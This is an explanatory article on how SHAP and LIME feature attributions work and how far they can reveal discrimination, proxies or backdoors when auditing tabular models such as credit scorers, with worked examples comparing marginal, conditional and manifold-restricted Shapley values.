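# Can Shapley-Value Feature Attributions Audit a Model for Hidden Behaviour?

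## What do SHAP and LIME compute?

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. Given one case, such as a loan application, an attribution method assigns each input feature a number, its attribution, for how much that feature contributed to the output. Income might get 0.30 and postcode 0.20. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, 2016) gets these numbers by fitting a simple model to the original model's outputs for similar cases. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations, 2017) is a family of methods and a software library that compute Shapley values, which come from a game-theory rule for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it.

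Developers use SHAP and LIME to debug their own models, and auditors use them to look for discrimination and other behaviour that a model's builders have not disclosed or noticed. Researchers have built models that discriminate but look fair under both methods, even though an auditor would expect a lender's model that relies on race to give a large attribution to race or a proxy for it. How much an auditor can conclude from reassuring attributions depends on what the two methods calculate.

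### The audit and what it looks for

In this kind of audit, the owner is the company or agency that built or runs the model, and the auditor comes from outside. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) formalises the arrangement. The owner keeps the model confidential. The auditor sends the owner inputs one at a time, and the owner returns the model's decision on each, with an explanation produced by a method both sides agreed on beforehand. When the auditor has seen enough, they answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the decision depends on a certain feature. *XAudit* studies other kinds of explanation than SHAP and LIME, but the same arrangement can be used with them.

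Their main analysis assumes that the owner answers truthfully. Bhattacharjee (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worries instead that a provider might give misleading explanations, and studies auditors who pool many decisions and explanations to check whether they are consistent. An auditor who can query the model can also compute attributions without the owner's explanations, because LIME and one of the main versions of SHAP need only the model's outputs.

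Yadav and colleagues also require that the audited property be testable, meaning that two models that give the same output on every possible input must have the property to the same degree. An owner's intentions are not testable in this sense, because a model designed to discriminate may return the same decisions as one that discriminates by accident.

"Hidden behaviour" means any of the following, where nobody has told the auditor about it:

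- Direct use of a protected attribute: the model's output depends on an input such as race, sex or age, on which the law restricts decisions.
- Use of a proxy: the output depends on a permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute. Yadav and colleagues give the example of a home postcode that stands in for race in a model that rejects loans, although race itself is nowhere in the data.
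- A backdoor: somebody has planted behaviour in the model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. A credit model with a backdoor might score everyone normally except applicants who ask for one exact sum.

An attribution method needs to do different things to expose direct use of race, use of a proxy for race, and a backdoor. If the model uses race directly, the auditor knows which column to check. A proxy is in a column that seems unrelated to race, and the auditor can recognise it only by knowing about the population, such as who lives in which postcode. A backdoor has no effect on nearly all the cases an auditor would think to query.

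### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley defined the Shapley value in a 1953 paper, reprinted as the second chapter of Roth's *The Shapley Value*. The paper studies cooperative games, in which any group of players can form a coalition $S$ and earn an amount $v(S)$. The problem is how to divide the earnings of the whole group when some players contribute more in some coalitions than in others.

Shapley's answer amounts to having the players enter a room one at a time in random order and crediting each with the amount by which the total rises when they arrive. Each player's credit is then averaged over all possible orders. Shapley (1967) describes this average, in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

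For example, suppose a lender's model uses income and postcode to estimate the risk that a borrower will default. With neither feature known, the expected score is 0.30, the average over all applicants. For one particular applicant, the expected score is 0.50 if only income is known and 0.40 if only postcode is known. With both known, the score is 0.80, and the lender refuses the loan. The attributions for the two features must add up to 0.50, the rise from 0.30 to 0.80.

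| Order in which the features become known | Income adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then postcode | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Postcode, then income | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Each feature adds more when it comes second, because this income and this postcode together have a larger effect on the model's output than the sum of their separate effects. Averaging over the orders keeps the result from depending on which order is chosen.

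For $d$ players in a set $N$, the general formula for player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The difference in parentheses is what player $i$ adds to the coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. The members of $S$ can arrive in $|S|!$ orders and the players after $i$ in $(d-|S|-1)!$ orders, out of $d!$ orders in all. In the credit game each fraction equals one half, so a plain average of two numbers was enough.

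Shapley justified this formula with four axioms rather than with the story about the room. It is the only formula that satisfies all four, and each one gives an auditor some assurance about the resulting numbers.

- Efficiency: the attributions sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the value with everyone present minus the value with nobody present. For the refused applicant, 0.30 + 0.20 accounts for the whole 0.50. An auditor who receives attributions for only some of the columns can tell how much is missing.
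- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same share. The names and the order of the columns therefore make no difference. Symmetry also means that two columns doing identical work divide the credit equally, so each looks less important than a single column would.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives zero. If postcode has an attribution other than zero, then knowing the postcode changed the expected score in at least one coalition. The reverse does not follow, since positive and negative contributions can cancel.
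- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, each player's share in it is the sum of that player's shares in the two. As *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) points out, the attributions for a model that combines several smaller models linearly are then the same combination of the smaller models' attributions. An auditor can explain such a model part by part.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the main steps of a short proof that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies these axioms. The proof starts with games that pay 1 if all the members of some group are present and 0 otherwise. Players outside the group are null players and get zero. The members are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they split the 1 equally. Every other game is a weighted sum of these games, so additivity fixes the shares in all of them.

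The credit game can be split up this way. Income alone is worth 0.20, postcode alone is worth 0.10, and the two together add a further 0.20. Dividing that joint part equally gives income 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 and postcode 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, as in the table. Half of the postcode's attribution therefore comes from its interaction with income, which the final attributions don't show. An applicant with the same postcode and a different income could get a quite different attribution for postcode.

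The uniqueness result supports using Shapley values only to the extent that one accepts the axioms. Sarpong and Commey mention the Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory, which gives equal weight to every coalition a player might join. With three or more players, its shares need not add up to the total, so it can violate efficiency. Efficiency seems worth keeping for an audit because it lets the auditor check that the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the case being explained and the average output.

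### From players to features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned Shapley's rule into SHAP. The players are the input features of one case. The value function, the rule that gives the worth of a coalition, is the model's expected output when only the features in that coalition are known:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl(f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the case being explained, and $x_S$ contains its values for the features in $S$. The value $v$ is the model's average output when no features are known and its actual output $f(x)$ when all of them are known. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so SHAP must replace the unknown features with other values, and the attributions depend on which values it uses.

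Lundberg and Lee observed that LIME, SHAP and several other methods all produce an explanation of one form,

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 z_1 + \dots + \phi_d z_d$$

where each $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is known and 0 if it is not. They called these additive feature attribution methods. Building on an earlier theorem by the economist H. Peyton Young, they proved that, once one has fixed the value function, only Shapley values give such an explanation three properties. Local accuracy is efficiency under another name: the terms add up to the model's output. Missingness means that a feature absent from the case gets zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every coalition, the feature's attribution does not fall.

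Consistency is the property that matters most when an auditor compares two versions of a model, and it is surprisingly easy to violate. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) illustrate this in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* with two small models of disease risk. In model A, the risk is 80 for a patient who has both fever and cough, and 0 for anyone else. Model B is the same except that a cough always adds 10. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average risk is 20 in model A and 25 in model B.

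An older method credits each symptom with the change in expected risk at the point where the model tests for it, which amounts to using a single order. Model A tests for fever first, and the older method gives a patient with both symptoms 20 for fever and 40 for cough. Model B tests for cough first, and the same patient gets 25 for cough and 40 for fever. Model B relies more on cough than Model A does, yet the older method lowers cough's attribution from 40 to 25. Cough's Shapley value correctly rises from 30 to 35. An auditor using the older method to check whether a lender had reduced its reliance on postcode could therefore conclude the opposite of the truth.

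Averaging over orders can hide how a model responds to a feature, though. In a user study, Lundberg and Lee used a different sickness score: 5 for a patient with exactly one of two symptoms, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, starting from 0, the first symptom adds 5 and the second subtracts 3, so averaging over the two orders gives each an attribution of 1. This is correct as an average, and Lundberg and Lee found that the way people divided the credit themselves agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME. But the attribution doesn't show that each symptom has a large effect that changes sign depending on whether the other is present.

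### The cost of exactness, and how TreeSHAP avoids it

The Shapley formula needs the value of every coalition, and each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions. With 20 features there are just over a million, and with 30 there are more than a billion. The value of each coalition is an expectation, which may take many calls to the model to estimate. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features, fewer than many credit models use.

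One remedy is to average over a random sample of the orders. The estimate is right on average, but its error shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders sampled, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

In 2018 Lundberg and colleagues published TreeSHAP, a shortcut for computing exact Shapley values for tree ensembles, which lenders and insurers often use for tabular data. Each decision tree in an ensemble sends a case through a series of questions (is income below 20,000?) until it reaches an end point, called a leaf, that holds a number. The ensemble adds up the numbers from hundreds or thousands of trees. TreeSHAP uses this structure to shorten the calculation.

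To find the value of a single coalition in a tree, an algorithm starts at the top. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that matches the applicant's value. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. The weighted average of the leaves is the expected output. Repeating this for every coalition would take time proportional to $TL2^M$, for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each and $M$ features. TreeSHAP in effect sends all the coalitions down the tree in one pass and tracks the proportion that reaches each leaf. It has to track coalitions of different sizes separately, because the fraction in the Shapley formula depends on size. Because Shapley values are additive, it can then sum the results over the trees.

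The time falls to the order of $TLD^2$, where $D$ is the depth of the deepest tree, and no longer depends on the number of features. Lundberg and colleagues reported that an ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 input features, took 0.08 seconds per explanation. Going through every coalition would have meant evaluating about $10^{30}$ of them. However, TreeSHAP needs the model's file, from which it reads the questions, the leaves and the training counts. An auditor who can only send queries has to rely on the owner to run it, or use a method that treats the model as a black box.

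### LIME, step by step

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), is designed to work on any classifier. It relies on the idea that a model whose behaviour is complicated overall may still behave almost linearly near a single case.

1. Describe the case as a row of switches, all of them on. For a text, each switch stands for the presence of a word. For an image, it stands for a patch of similar pixels, which turns grey when the switch is off.
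2. Perturb the case: turn off a random selection of switches, and repeat this many times to get a sample of altered versions.
3. Translate every altered version back into an input of the normal kind, send it to the model and record the output.
4. Give every altered version a weight according to its distance $D$ from the original. Ribeiro and colleagues used $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for the original itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The kernel width, $\sigma$, sets how quickly it falls, and so what counts as near.
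5. Fit a linear model to the recorded outputs, with the switches as its inputs, so that close versions count for more than distant ones. To keep the explanation short, allow only $K$ features. A lasso, a form of regression that forces weak coefficients to zero, selects them, and least squares then sets their coefficients.
6. Read the coefficients of the linear model as the attributions.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

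$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $z'$ is a setting of the switches, $z$ is the corresponding input to the model, $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight from step 4 and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity.

In 2016, running LIME on a laptop with 5,000 altered versions of the input took under three seconds for a random forest of 1,000 trees and about ten minutes per prediction for Inception, Google's image network.

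One of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples shows why auditors took an interest. They trained a classifier on posts from old internet newsgroups to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94 per cent of the messages held back for testing. But LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection that its accuracy score did not reveal. Nobody had tried to conceal anything, and a human reader could easily recognise the suspicious words once LIME had listed them.

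Because LIME limits an explanation to $K$ features, a feature that just misses the cut gets a coefficient of exactly zero, whatever its effect on the model. Its absence from the explanation may mean only that $K$ other features had larger effects. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two further limits. Switches cannot express every kind of behaviour. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no selection of patches will explain that. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, no linear model will describe it well. They suggested reporting how well the linear model fits the altered versions with each explanation, and an auditor has good reason to ask for that figure.

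*The Right Tool for the Job* (2022), a survey of open-source auditing tools, recommends LIME for models whose inner workings are secret, but lists its unclear coverage as a drawback, because LIME does not mark the boundary of the region that an explanation describes. An explanation of one applicant's refusal may therefore not apply to another's.

### KernelSHAP: the same regression with other weights

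The formula for LIME's weights is a matter of judgement. Other formulas would also favour near versions over distant ones, and they would give other coefficients. Lundberg and Lee asked which weights, if any, would make the regression return Shapley values. They found that there is exactly one suitable choice. Drop the penalty for complexity, keep the squared error, and give a coalition $S$ out of $d$ features the weight

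$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

where $\binom{d}{|S|}$ is the number of coalitions of that size. This regression is KernelSHAP.

The denominator is zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite. The linear model must therefore match the values of these two coalitions exactly, which means that $\phi_0$ equals the average output and the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and that average. The fit is thus constrained to satisfy efficiency. Among the other coalitions, the very small and very large ones get the most weight. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine features has a weight of 0.1, while a coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014. LIME's weights are instead highest when nearly all switches are on and fall steadily as more are turned off, so a version with only one feature left has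 little weight.

The credit game is small enough to run both regressions by hand. KernelSHAP fixes the values of the empty and full coalitions at 0.30 and 0.80, so the attributions must sum to 0.50. Income alone adds 0.20 and postcode alone adds 0.10, which leaves 0.20 to assign. The two single-feature coalitions each have a weight of one half, so least squares splits the remaining 0.20 evenly, giving 0.30 for income and 0.20 for postcode, as before.

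For LIME, suppose the sample contains all four combinations equally often, a switched-off feature has the same effect as an unknown feature in the game, and each switch that is off halves a combination's weight.

| | Model's score | Weight in LIME | Weight in KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.30 | 1/4 | exact match required |
| Income only | 0.50 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Postcode only | 0.40 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
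| Both features | 0.80 | 1 | exact match required |
| Attribution of income | | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Attribution of postcode | | 0.23 | 0.20 |

LIME's line starts at 0.21, while the model's average is 0.30, and it reaches 0.78 for the applicant, whose actual score is 0.80. Its attributions therefore sum to about 0.57, although the applicant's score is only 0.50 above the average. LIME is designed to fit the model well near the case, not to make its attributions sum to that difference, so the mismatch is not an error. But an auditor cannot treat a LIME coefficient of 0.23 as a share of the applicant's score, as they could a Shapley value of 0.20. Both methods rank income ahead of postcode in this example, but their rankings can differ with more features and stronger interactions.

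The number of coalitions grows exponentially with the number of features, so with many features KernelSHAP runs its regression on a sample of coalitions. Its output is then an estimate of the Shapley values that varies from run to run. Lundberg and Lee tested KernelSHAP on decision trees with 10 and 100 input features, repeating each estimate 200 times, and found that it needed fewer calls to the model than sampling random feature orders did for similar accuracy. If an auditor pays for each query, or the model's owner limits the number of queries, this saving can let the audit cover more applicants.

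## How does SHAP treat a feature as absent?

Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so in the credit example SHAP has to use complete applications to calculate the expected score of 0.50 when only income is known. It keeps the applicant's income, replaces the postcode with other people's postcodes, runs the model on each result and averages the scores. The rows that supply the replacement values are called the background data, and an artificial input that combines some of the applicant's values with values from a background row is called a composite input.

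SHAP could draw the postcodes from all applicants, or only from applicants with the same income. If high earners and low earners live in different places, these two choices produce different postcodes, and therefore different expected scores and attributions.

### Two ways to fill the gap

The marginal value function draws replacements without regard to the known features:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S, x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

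Here $\bar S$ is the set of absent features and $x^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th of $K$ background rows. The absent features all take their values from the same row, so those values are consistent with each other, but they may not be consistent with the known features. For example, a composite input can combine an applicant's age of 19 with somebody else's thirty years in the same job.

The conditional value function, which Lundberg and Lee used to define SHAP, draws replacements only from cases that match the known features:

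$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

The conditional average excludes a 19-year-old with thirty years in a job, because no such person exists. Many papers call marginal values "off-manifold" or "interventional" and conditional values "on-manifold" or "observational", where the manifold is the region of possible inputs that real data occupy. If all the features are statistically independent, marginal and conditional values are equal.

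The conditional function is hard to estimate, so Lundberg and Lee approximated it with the marginal function, assuming that the features are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) pointed out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the SHAP software therefore computes a different quantity from the one its theory defines.

| Explainer | How it fills in absent features |
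|---|---|
| KernelSHAP (KernelExplainer in the SHAP library) | Marginal |
| TreeSHAP as published in 2018 | Follows both branches at an unknown split, weighted by training counts |
| TreeExplainer in the SHAP library, by late 2019 | Marginal |
| shapr, a package for the R language | Conditional |

The 2018 version of TreeSHAP assumes that features follow "the distribution generated by the tree", as Lundberg explained in an email to Sundararajan and Najmi (2019, *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*). This need not be the distribution of the data. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) compared TreeSHAP with marginal and conditional Shapley values on survey data about drug use. TreeSHAP's results roughly followed the marginal values, but gave extra credit to the most predictive feature, because trees tend to split on that feature first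 and the algorithm favours features near the top. An auditor who receives TreeSHAP attributions from a model's owner should therefore ask which version of the software produced them.

### Two models that agree on every real person

A small example, based on one by Janzing and colleagues, shows how far the two value functions can differ. In real data, features A and B are both 0 for half of all people and both 1 for the other half. Model $f$ returns A and ignores B, while model $g$ returns B and ignores A, so the two models give the same output for every real person. The table shows the value of each coalition and the resulting attributions for a person with A = 1 and B = 1.

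| Features known | $f$, marginal | $g$, marginal | $f$ or $g$, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A only | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B only | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Attribution of B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When only B is known, the marginal function keeps B = 1 and draws A from the background data, so half of its inputs are (1, 1) and half are (0, 1). Model $f$ returns 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for (0, 1), so the average is 0.5. The conditional function uses only people with B = 1, all of whom also have A = 1, so the average is 1.

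The marginal attributions correctly show which column each model reads, but only because $f$ and $g$ give different outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0), which no real person has. Many other models also agree with $f$ and $g$ on all real people. One of them returns 1 only when both features are 1, and its marginal attributions are 0.25 for each feature. Marginal attributions can therefore depend on a model's outputs for inputs that never occur and that nobody has tested, and an owner can exploit this to mislead an auditor.

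The conditional attributions are the same for both models because the models agree wherever there are data. But each model's attributions give half the credit to a feature that the model ignores. An ignored feature can receive credit even when the correlation is imperfect. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, analyse a version in which B matches A with probability $p$. For a person with B = 1, the conditional attribution of B under model $f$ is $(p - 0.5)/2$. It is 0.20 if the features match 90 per cent of the time, and it reaches zero only when B carries no information about A. The marginal attribution of B is zero for every $p$.

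The null player axiom, by which a player who adds nothing receives nothing, applies to the game rather than the model. In the conditional game, learning B changes the expected output of $f$ because it reveals A. B is therefore not a null player, and it can receive credit without violating the axiom even though $f$ never reads it. An auditor can infer from the axiom that a feature the model ignores gets zero, but only if the value function is marginal.

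The marginal approach still leaves open whether to draw the absent features together or separately. Sundararajan and Najmi note that an earlier method, by Datta, Sen and Zick, draws each one separately, so the absent features need not fit each other either. For the model that returns 1 only when both features are 1, this lowers the average output from 0.5 to 0.25, because half of the artificial people now have mismatched features. The attributions at (1, 1) rise from 0.25 to 0.375 each. Two analysts could therefore report different "marginal Shapley values" for the same model and the same person.

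### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) named the dispute in the title of their paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* The dispute is over whether an attribution should describe what the model computes from its inputs or what the inputs indicate about the outcome in the population they come from.

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal values with an argument about causes. They distinguish a person's real income from the number in the income column. An auditor can type a different number into that column without changing anything about the person or the other columns. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, $do(X_S = x_S)$ stands for setting variables by hand in this way, as opposed to observing that they happen to have those values. Setting some inputs by hand leaves the others with their usual distribution, so

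$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

which is the marginal value function. Observing a high income, by contrast, also says something about the postcode, and the conditional function mixes the effects of the two columns. The argument requires no theory of how income and postcode affect each other in the world, because the only causal claim is that a model's inputs produce its output.

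Sundararajan and Najmi warn that conditional attributions could lead an auditor to believe that a lender's model relies on a prohibited feature when it does not. They fitted a linear model of diabetes progression to data on 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten features, yet the other seven received nonzero conditional attributions.

They also found that conditional values can fail to reflect the model when data are sparse. Suppose every one of an applicant's values is unique in the data set, as may well happen if incomes are recorded to the penny. Once any one feature is known, only the applicant's own row matches, so the first feature in each order gets all the credit. Averaging over the orders then gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does. In the diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise to the features made all ten attributions identical. Treating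 nearby values as matches avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how close two values must be to count as a match.

In arguing for conditional values, Frye and colleagues object that marginal values depend on a model's outputs for composite inputs unlike any it was trained on, where its behaviour may be erratic. They give the example of handwritten digits, where combining some pixels from one digit with the rest from another produces images that no one would write. An explanation based on a classifier's response to such images may have little to do with why it recognised the original.

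Frye and colleagues tested the objection on synthetic data with 20 features and 10,000 cases, 1 per cent of which were outliers. In an ordinary case, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five features followed the opposite value. A model learned to detect the outliers with perfect accuracy, and an explanation of an outlier counted as correct if those five features received the five largest attributions. The marginal explanations were wrong for a quarter of the outliers with little noise and for two-thirds with the most noise. The conditional explanations were wrong far less often. The marginal method had joined parts of different cases into inputs that looked like outliers, and the model had flagged them.

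Conditional values also have a clear meaning when a model is very accurate. If its predicted probabilities match the true ones, the value of a coalition is the true probability of the outcome given the known features. Each feature's credit then reflects how well it predicts the outcome. Frye and colleagues checked this on the drug-use data, where a model predicted from ten yes-or-no answers whether a person had taken LSD. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the answers and computed how much accuracy each answer added on average. The results agreed with the conditional values of the single original model. They also argue that conditional values can reveal reliance on sensitive features that marginal values miss.

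Neither side's experiments settle the dispute, because each test assumes the goal that its own side favours. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models and found that marginal values came closer to the right answer than conditional ones. They defined the right answer as a feature's coefficient multiplied by the distance of its value from the average, which is exactly the marginal Shapley value for a linear model. In the outlier test, the right answer was the set of features that broke the pattern in the data, whatever the model did with them. The outlier test does show that composite inputs can change an explanation substantially even when nobody has tampered with the model.

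Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) report in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that Chen and colleagues advise analysts to "pick one's poison" for the application at hand. An auditor therefore needs to decide which question to answer before choosing the software. Marginal values are suited to checking whether a lender's model uses the postcode column, since that depends only on the model. Checking whether the information in a postcode is associated with refusals calls for conditional values, because the answer also depends on the population.

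Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues reject the choice in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). They argue that turning a model into a cooperative game gives the attributions mathematical properties that people may not expect of an explanation, and that the results do not suit the purposes people want explanations for. They advise against Shapley values except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation. The A and B example gives their view some support, since a reader who knows only that B has an attribution of 0.25 cannot tell whether the model uses B, ignores it, or needs both features.

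### The difficulty of estimating conditional values

An analyst can compute marginal values by copying feature values between rows. Computing conditional values requires knowing how the features vary together, and datasets with many or continuous features rarely have enough matching rows to average over.

As one remedy, Frye and colleagues propose training a second model to predict the first model's output from whichever features are visible. Yeh and colleagues proved that the best possible fit to a finite data set reproduces the averages over exactly matching rows, so a flexible enough second model has the same problem with sparse data. They illustrated this with a model that computes $10x_1 - 10x_2$ and ignores a third feature, using an input where the third feature has an extreme value. Even with 100,000 rows of data, the second-model method gave the ignored feature more credit than the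 two used features received on average. Sampling from an estimated distribution brought the ignored feature's credit close to zero, but it took more than 10,000 rows. It also needed 10 to 100 calls to the model for each coalition, while most of the alternatives needed one.

### Attempts at a middle way

Yeh and colleagues wanted a value function that still responds to the model but gives little weight to unrealistic inputs. Their Joint Baseline Shapley value, or JBshap, fills in absent features from a single reference case $x'$, the baseline, and multiplies the model's output by the density $p$, a measure of how common such inputs are in the data:

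$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\;p(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

A composite input that almost never occurs has a density near zero and so contributes almost nothing. Yeh and colleagues proved that this is the only value function that satisfies a set of axioms they consider reasonable, one of which is robustness. Suppose two models $f_1$ and $f_2$ satisfy $|f_1(x) - f_2(x)|\,p(x) \le \varepsilon$ for every input $x$, so that they can differ a great deal only on rare inputs. A value function is robust if its values for the two models never differ by more than a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$.

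Marginal values fail this test, and Yeh and colleagues proved that conditional values fail it too. Conditional values do not depend on inputs that never occur, but they can depend heavily on inputs that occur very rarely. If an applicant has an extremely unusual value for some feature, the conditional function averages over only the few people who share it. Two models that differ only for those people can therefore get very different attributions for that applicant.

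Yeh and colleagues also found this effect on census data, when they compared two models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The models made the same prediction for over 99 per cent of test cases but behaved differently in low-density regions. The marginal attribution of sex was clearly positive for one model and negative for the other. The conditional attribution kept its sign but fell by more than half, while the JBshap attribution fell only slightly. An auditor therefore cannot assume that conditional values are unaffected by odd behaviour in low-density regions.

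JBshap needs an estimate of the density, which takes less time to obtain than conditional distributions. On photographs in 50 classes, Yeh and colleagues took 74 seconds to train a classifier for estimating the density and 2,976 seconds to train the second model that conditional values required. Computing the Shapley values then took about half an hour per image with either method.

Taufiq and colleagues make the more basic objection that JBshap explains the product of the model and the density, not the model itself. They give an example with two independent, normally distributed features and the model $f(x) = \exp(x_1^2/2)$. The density contains the factor $\exp(-x_1^2/2)$, which cancels the model's output, so the product depends only on $x_2$. A version of JBshap that averages over many baselines therefore gives all the credit to $x_2$ and none to $x_1$, even though the model uses only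 $x_1$.

Their own proposal, ManifoldShap, keeps the marginal approach but discards unrealistic composite inputs. The analyst chooses a region $Z$ of realistic inputs, for instance the smallest region that holds 99.9 per cent of the data, and averages only over composite inputs that fall inside it:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\, X \in Z\bigr]$$

In practice, the analyst needs a classifier for whether an input belongs to $Z$. If two models differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere in $Z$, their ManifoldShap value functions also differ by at most $\delta$, no matter how much the models differ outside $Z$. This guarantee does not hold for marginal values, conditional values or JBshap.

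Taufiq and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy that comes with this robustness. They used two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that depended only on the first, and counted how often each method ranked the second feature higher. Marginal values never did, ManifoldShap did in 4 per cent of cases, the averaged version of JBshap in about 20 per cent and conditional values in more than 30 per cent. They then tested a model with the same outputs inside a region holding 99.9 per cent of the data and different outputs outside it. For this model, marginal values ranked the second feature higher in more than half of the cases, and ManifoldShap did in about 10 per cent, the lowest of any method.

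As $Z$ grows to include every possible input, ManifoldShap turns into the marginal method and becomes sensitive to composite inputs again. A smaller $Z$ excludes more of the inputs that would show which feature the model uses. ManifoldShap can also give credit to a feature the model ignores if that feature affects whether an input counts as realistic. An auditor who uses ManifoldShap has to report $Z$ along with the attributions and defend the choice.

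The compromise fails when features are almost interchangeable. Taufiq and colleagues found that ManifoldShap behaved much like conditional values at a correlation of 0.99. In the A and B example, where the correlation is perfect, the only realistic inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). ManifoldShap gives each feature 0.25 for both $f$ and $g$, and so does JBshap with a baseline of (0, 0). Any value function that ignores inputs that never occur will fail to distinguish $f$ from $g$, because they differ only on those inputs.

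## How much do attributions depend on the background data, the sample and the encoding?

The marginal value function fills in absent features from the background data, so a marginal Shapley value compares one person with a chosen group of people. In a linear model, the attribution of feature $i$ is its weight times the distance between the person's value and the background average:

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

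Suppose a lender's model adds 0.01 to the risk score for each year of age. For a 30-year-old applicant, age gets an attribution of 0 if the average age in the background data is 30, and −0.15 if it is 45. Both figures are right, because the attribution measures the effect of the applicant's age relative to the background average. But an auditor who saw only the 0 could easily take it to mean that the model ignores age.

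### Choosing the comparison group

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) used an artificial example with two population groups, such as men and women applying for credit. They explained the model's prediction for the same person twice, first with only that person's group as the background and then with the whole data set. Changing the background moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another.

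If every background row has the same sex as the applicant, replacing the applicant's sex with a background value never changes the input, so sex gets an attribution of exactly zero, even if the model marks down every woman. Before reading any attributions, an auditor should check that the background includes people with different values of the protected attribute being audited.

The background also sets the total that the attributions must add up to. The refused applicant in the credit example had a score of 0.80 against an average of 0.30 for all applicants, which left 0.50 to divide among the features. Against a background of other refused applicants with an average score of 0.75, only 0.05 would remain. That comparison could help explain why this applicant scored slightly worse than other refused applicants, but it is a poor way to find out why the lender refused this applicant.

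Some analysts replace the background with a single reference row, which needs only one run of the model per coalition. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attributions. For example, a row of zeros describes a newborn with no income, and a row of averages describes someone whose sex falls between the two codes.

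### How many background rows are enough?

By default, the SHAP library's standard tool for filling in tabular features uses at most 100 background rows. If an analyst supplies more, SHAP draws a random sample from them. Since version 0.52.0, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), the library has logged a message when it does this, but at a level that Python does not display by default. The sampling function also has a fixed default seed, so rerunning a script will normally select the same 100 rows. The attributions then look stable only because each run uses the same sample. ModelOriented's kernelshap package for R instead uses 200 background rows if the analyst supplies no background and has enough data.

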